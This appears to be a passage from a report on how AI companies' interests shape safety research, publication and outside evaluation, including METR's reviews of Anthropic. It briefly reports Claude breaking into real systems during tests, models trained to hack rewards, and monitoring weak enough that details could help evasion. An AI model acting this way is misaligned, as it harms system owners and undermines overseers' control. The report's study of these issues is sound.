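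A finding is probably also more likely to affect deployed models when a company's own staff replicate it. OpenAI did this with emergent misalignment, and Anthropic showed that a related problem could arise in its own training environments. But companies may choose to replicate findings they already think are important, in which case the replication reflects their interest and doesn't cause them to act on the finding.

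These conclusions rest on four main cases, and the possible causes overlap. Inoculation prompting required few resources, was commercially useful and was familiar to insiders, so nobody can say which of these mattered most. The cases are also well known, partly because the findings had an effect or something went badly wrong. Companies may have ignored many other useful safety findings without any public consequence.

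A company can also adopt a safety practice and then fail to follow it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward system during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

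## Whether company interests shape what safety research is done and published

Companies can act only on safety findings that somebody has made and shared. Company interests could therefore affect safety by influencing which questions researchers choose, what data they can get and what they are allowed to publish.

### What safety papers are about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. They collected papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". They then used an OpenAI model to reject about two-thirds of the candidates and sort the rest into eight categories. This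 left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

Those are raw counts. For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. After this adjustment, there were 255 company papers and 438 university papers.

The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before deployment. They published much less on what happens once people use the models, and academics did most of the research on ethics and bias. Laboratory tests can miss many problems that arise in use. For example, a company that builds a product on a model's API may leave out safeguards that the developer includes in its chatbot. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how often this happens.

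The split between work before and after deployment is rough. Each paper could have only one category, and alignment was defined as pre-deployment work, so several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were counted as pre-deployment even though people encounter these problems in finished products. Strauss and colleagues therefore also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks. After adjusting for authorship, they found such words in 4% of companies' generative AI papers and 6% of universities'.

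Dividing their adjusted counts by the total number of papers from each side (1,527 from companies and 3,578 from universities) shows where the difference comes from:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
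| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies did much less research than universities on medicine and misinformation. Without those two topics, the shares are about 3.5% for companies and 3.2% for universities. Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to invented facts and coding errors as universities did, perhaps because customers notice these mistakes and complain. Commercial interest can evidently favour some kinds of safety research.

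The 4% and 6% figures also overstate the neglect, because many of the papers that matched the search were not about safety, including 82% of those on finance. Applying the safety share that Strauss and colleagues give for each topic leaves roughly 110 safety papers on these subjects, about one in six of the safety papers in their adjusted count. That is still not many for subjects that have already led to lawsuits. None of the papers on behavioural risks covered addiction or emotional attachment, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

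Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. This attention could lead students towards the topics that companies prefer. But researchers may cite a company's paper just because they used its model, and a few famous papers can dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's other papers combined.

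### Do incentives explain the choice of topics?

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined what companies gain from each kind of safety research. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only research on developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, so their count can't show whether companies neglected systems already in use.

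Of the papers, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about reliability on unusual inputs and 11% about tests for dangerous properties. Only one was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make dangerous to study them. None were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about how to use a model safely if it might be working against its developer.

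Delaney and colleagues then considered whether each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three. Research on model organisms does little for a product, and it could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and help prove in court that the company knew about a danger. Delaney and colleagues expected work on model organisms to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported it.

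That forecast has not held up well. Anthropic has since trained models to hack their rewards and published the alarming results, and OpenAI has published alarming results from models it trained on bad advice. Employees' values, which Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis, may explain why companies published work that seemed to go against their interests. The companies may also have decided that such research makes them look responsible. If so, the theory can explain almost any choice of topic after the fact, which makes it hard to test.

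A larger study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), found a similar neglect of deployed systems in conference papers. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 0.8%, or about 17, drew on evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Nearly 94% of the safety papers used automated metrics, and about 1% studied people.

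Silva and Oduro's main concern is racism. None of the safety papers' abstracts named Black communities, and when safety measures such as toxicity filters harmed speakers of African American English, researchers treated the harm as an ethics problem. This result is partly due to Silva and Oduro's definitions, which put most research on social bias in the ethics category. They acknowledge this but point out that the definitions do not fully explain the near-absence of race from safety papers. Safety papers could still have discussed race, and only eight did.

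Silva and Oduro did not separate companies from universities, so their study can't show whether companies caused the neglect. Only 28 of the safety papers covered dangerous abilities, biological risks, scheming by AI systems or methods of controlling such systems, although companies often cite these dangers as reasons for caution. If companies were steering the field towards the risks they talk about, there should be more papers on these subjects. Researchers may instead prefer problems they can study cheaply with a downloaded model and an automatic score. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training together made up 72% of the papers.

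The companies' choices may also have an innocent explanation. They have the largest models and the most computing power, so it makes sense for them to study how to train and test those models while academics study the effects on society. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the influence of people worried about human extinction, a concern that is not commercial. Companies also do some work on deployed products without publishing it, so a problem missing from their papers has not necessarily been neglected. But outsiders cannot learn from an unpublished fix or check that it worked.

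The counts show large gaps in the research but don't establish that company interests caused them. Universities neglect many of the same topics, but that doesn't rule out company influence, because academics can hardly study deployed systems without data, and the companies control most of it.

### The data only companies have

According to Strauss and colleagues, outsiders need four kinds of information that only companies have: records of users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust a model's behaviour, and results of internal tests. Companies also record how long people use a product and what keeps them coming back. These records could show whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some groups, or whether people become more isolated after months of use.

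Companies publish summaries of some safety information, such as system cards for new models. Anthropic has also reported on criminals who used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware, and has published research using Clio, a tool that finds patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses using its API. When companies partner with academics, they usually limit access tightly and require company approval before publication.

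Outsiders otherwise depend on news reports, their own tests and a few public collections of conversations. WildChat, for example, contains a million conversations that researchers collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to share their chats. People who know strangers may read their messages probably say less about the subjects safety researchers most need to understand, such as suicidal thoughts.

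Companies have good reasons not to publish users' conversations. Strauss and colleagues suggest a system of tiered access, modelled on the reporting of financial trades. Companies would provide privacy-protected records of how people used high-risk products, technical traces of what the system did, and details of which model was running. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest.

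Privacy protection would make some questions harder to answer. Strauss and colleagues propose differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's records were included. Let M be the noisy procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one person. For any set of possible results S, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

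A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If each person can change a count by no more than one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, or 10 here. That much noise would hardly affect a count of 50,000 people who asked about medicines, but it would obscure a count of six people whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves. Researchers looking for rare harms would therefore need the deeper access that Strauss and colleagues reserve for auditors, so it matters a great deal who gets accredited and who decides.

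### Legal protection for outside testers

Testing a chatbot's safeguards can look the same as trying to misuse it. Both may involve sending thousands of requests for forbidden information, and both may break the company's terms of service, so the company could close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed protections for people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Companies would commit not to take legal action against them or suspend their accounts for doing the research.

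Voluntary promises would be quick to introduce, but each company would write its own and could interpret "good faith" narrowly. Strauss and colleagues want protection for companies as well as researchers. They argue that companies won't share records of harm that can be used against them in court. They compare this protection to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and prevents anyone from suing them for a report made in good faith.

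The comparison works better for regulators than for academics. Banks send those reports to a government agency, and the law forbids them to reveal that a report exists. A similar system for AI might give the government a great deal of information but publish none of it. Protecting companies from lawsuits could also deprive people harmed by a product of a way to get compensation. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies only from claims over sharing data, not from claims over the harm itself.

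### Working inside the companies

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. In October, Akinai Kanehiro reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

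Preparing for outside scrutiny had already helped Anthropic find a problem it had missed. In July, after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material to share with METR noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

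This is one of the clearest recorded benefits of outside access, and it came before METR had analysed the material. An academic with an ordinary account could have done little, because nobody outside the company knew the transcripts existed.

### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Evaluators with inside access also learn trade secrets. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to their rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch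 evaluators at work and barring those placed at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details and that evaluators could state when it had made large cuts.

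Neither company denied wanting some control. But Reuters relied on anonymous sources and described negotiating positions, which are often tougher than the final terms. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. According to Stan, Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some developers, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

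The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes a model much better at hiding its reasoning, for example, rivals would like to know about the method, and the public needs to know about the danger. A rule that lets companies remove only trade secrets would not settle whether they could remove this finding.

Evaluators may also censor their own reports to win the next contract, without the company having to do it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in September, was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic is paying Faculty and acknowledged in the announcement that this is not how things should work. Delaney and colleagues had warned in 2024 that companies may prefer to hire evaluators who set easier tests, much as some businesses have found lenient accountants.

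### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews in October and November 2026 took place under several different terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Its reasons included that Anthropic's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knew about was unlikely to do great harm, and that the company's safeguards would probably stop most of the rest.

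In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR staff assessed this argument using the internal version of the report. They tentatively agreed that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

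The public version left out some of the evidence behind this judgement. Examples that Anthropic had withheld led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason for withholding the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. Even so, a careful outsider who read only the public report would have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

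Anthropic nevertheless gave METR the examples and let it publish the criticism. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and clarity after hearing Anthropic's comments, but changed none of its conclusions.

Two weeks later, METR published work based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR was again free to disagree with the company in public. But Anthropic cut a lot of evidence from the accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

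METR could tell readers that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more important, because another expert who saw the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion.

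The company's formal rights did not reliably predict what it removed. Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely but cut nothing, and it made its heaviest cuts after giving METR more access. This makes sense because a reviewer who sees more secrets is more likely to write things the company wants to keep unpublished. Deeper access can improve a reviewer's judgements while making them harder for outsiders to check.

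Redactions have mattered less in some of METR's other work. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information METR had seen was important to its conclusions. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) also relied on an unredacted company document and found that Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly.

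All these reviews required Anthropic's cooperation. They are good evidence that Anthropic tolerates published criticism from METR. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat an evaluator it did not know, or how other companies would respond to findings that threatened a launch.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

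The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and a company can enforce that rule without wanting to hide a danger. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether OpenAI treated the three fairly. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR. That would hurt safety research, although nobody has measured whether it has happened.

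### Grants and fellowships

Companies also pay for safety research by people they don't employ. In December 2023, OpenAI and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. A year later, Anthropic announced a fellowship that provides a stipend, mentoring by its staff and money for computing.

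The main condition for funding in both programmes is the research topic. OpenAI asked for work on topics such as interpretability and supervising systems that people can't easily check. Anthropic's fellows choose projects that fit the company's research priorities, mostly use open-weight models or public APIs, and aim to publish their results. These topics are worthwhile, and the money supports people who otherwise couldn't study them. But neither programme is an obvious place to propose studying whether its sponsor should have released a product.

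Fellowships can also affect whom researchers want to please. A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if nobody there would object to the research. But that hope could also encourage the fellow to look for serious flaws, since finding one may impress the company more than finding nothing.

There seems to be no published study of whether these grants and fellowships change the results of AI safety research. The best evidence of such effects comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. But drug trials usually test the sponsor's own product, while much company-funded safety research is about AI models in general, so the effect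 could be much smaller in AI safety.

A fair test would compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers. It could track over several years how often each group studied the sponsor's models, how critical their findings were and whether they later joined the company. The companies hold the list of rejected applicants, so they would have to agree to the study.
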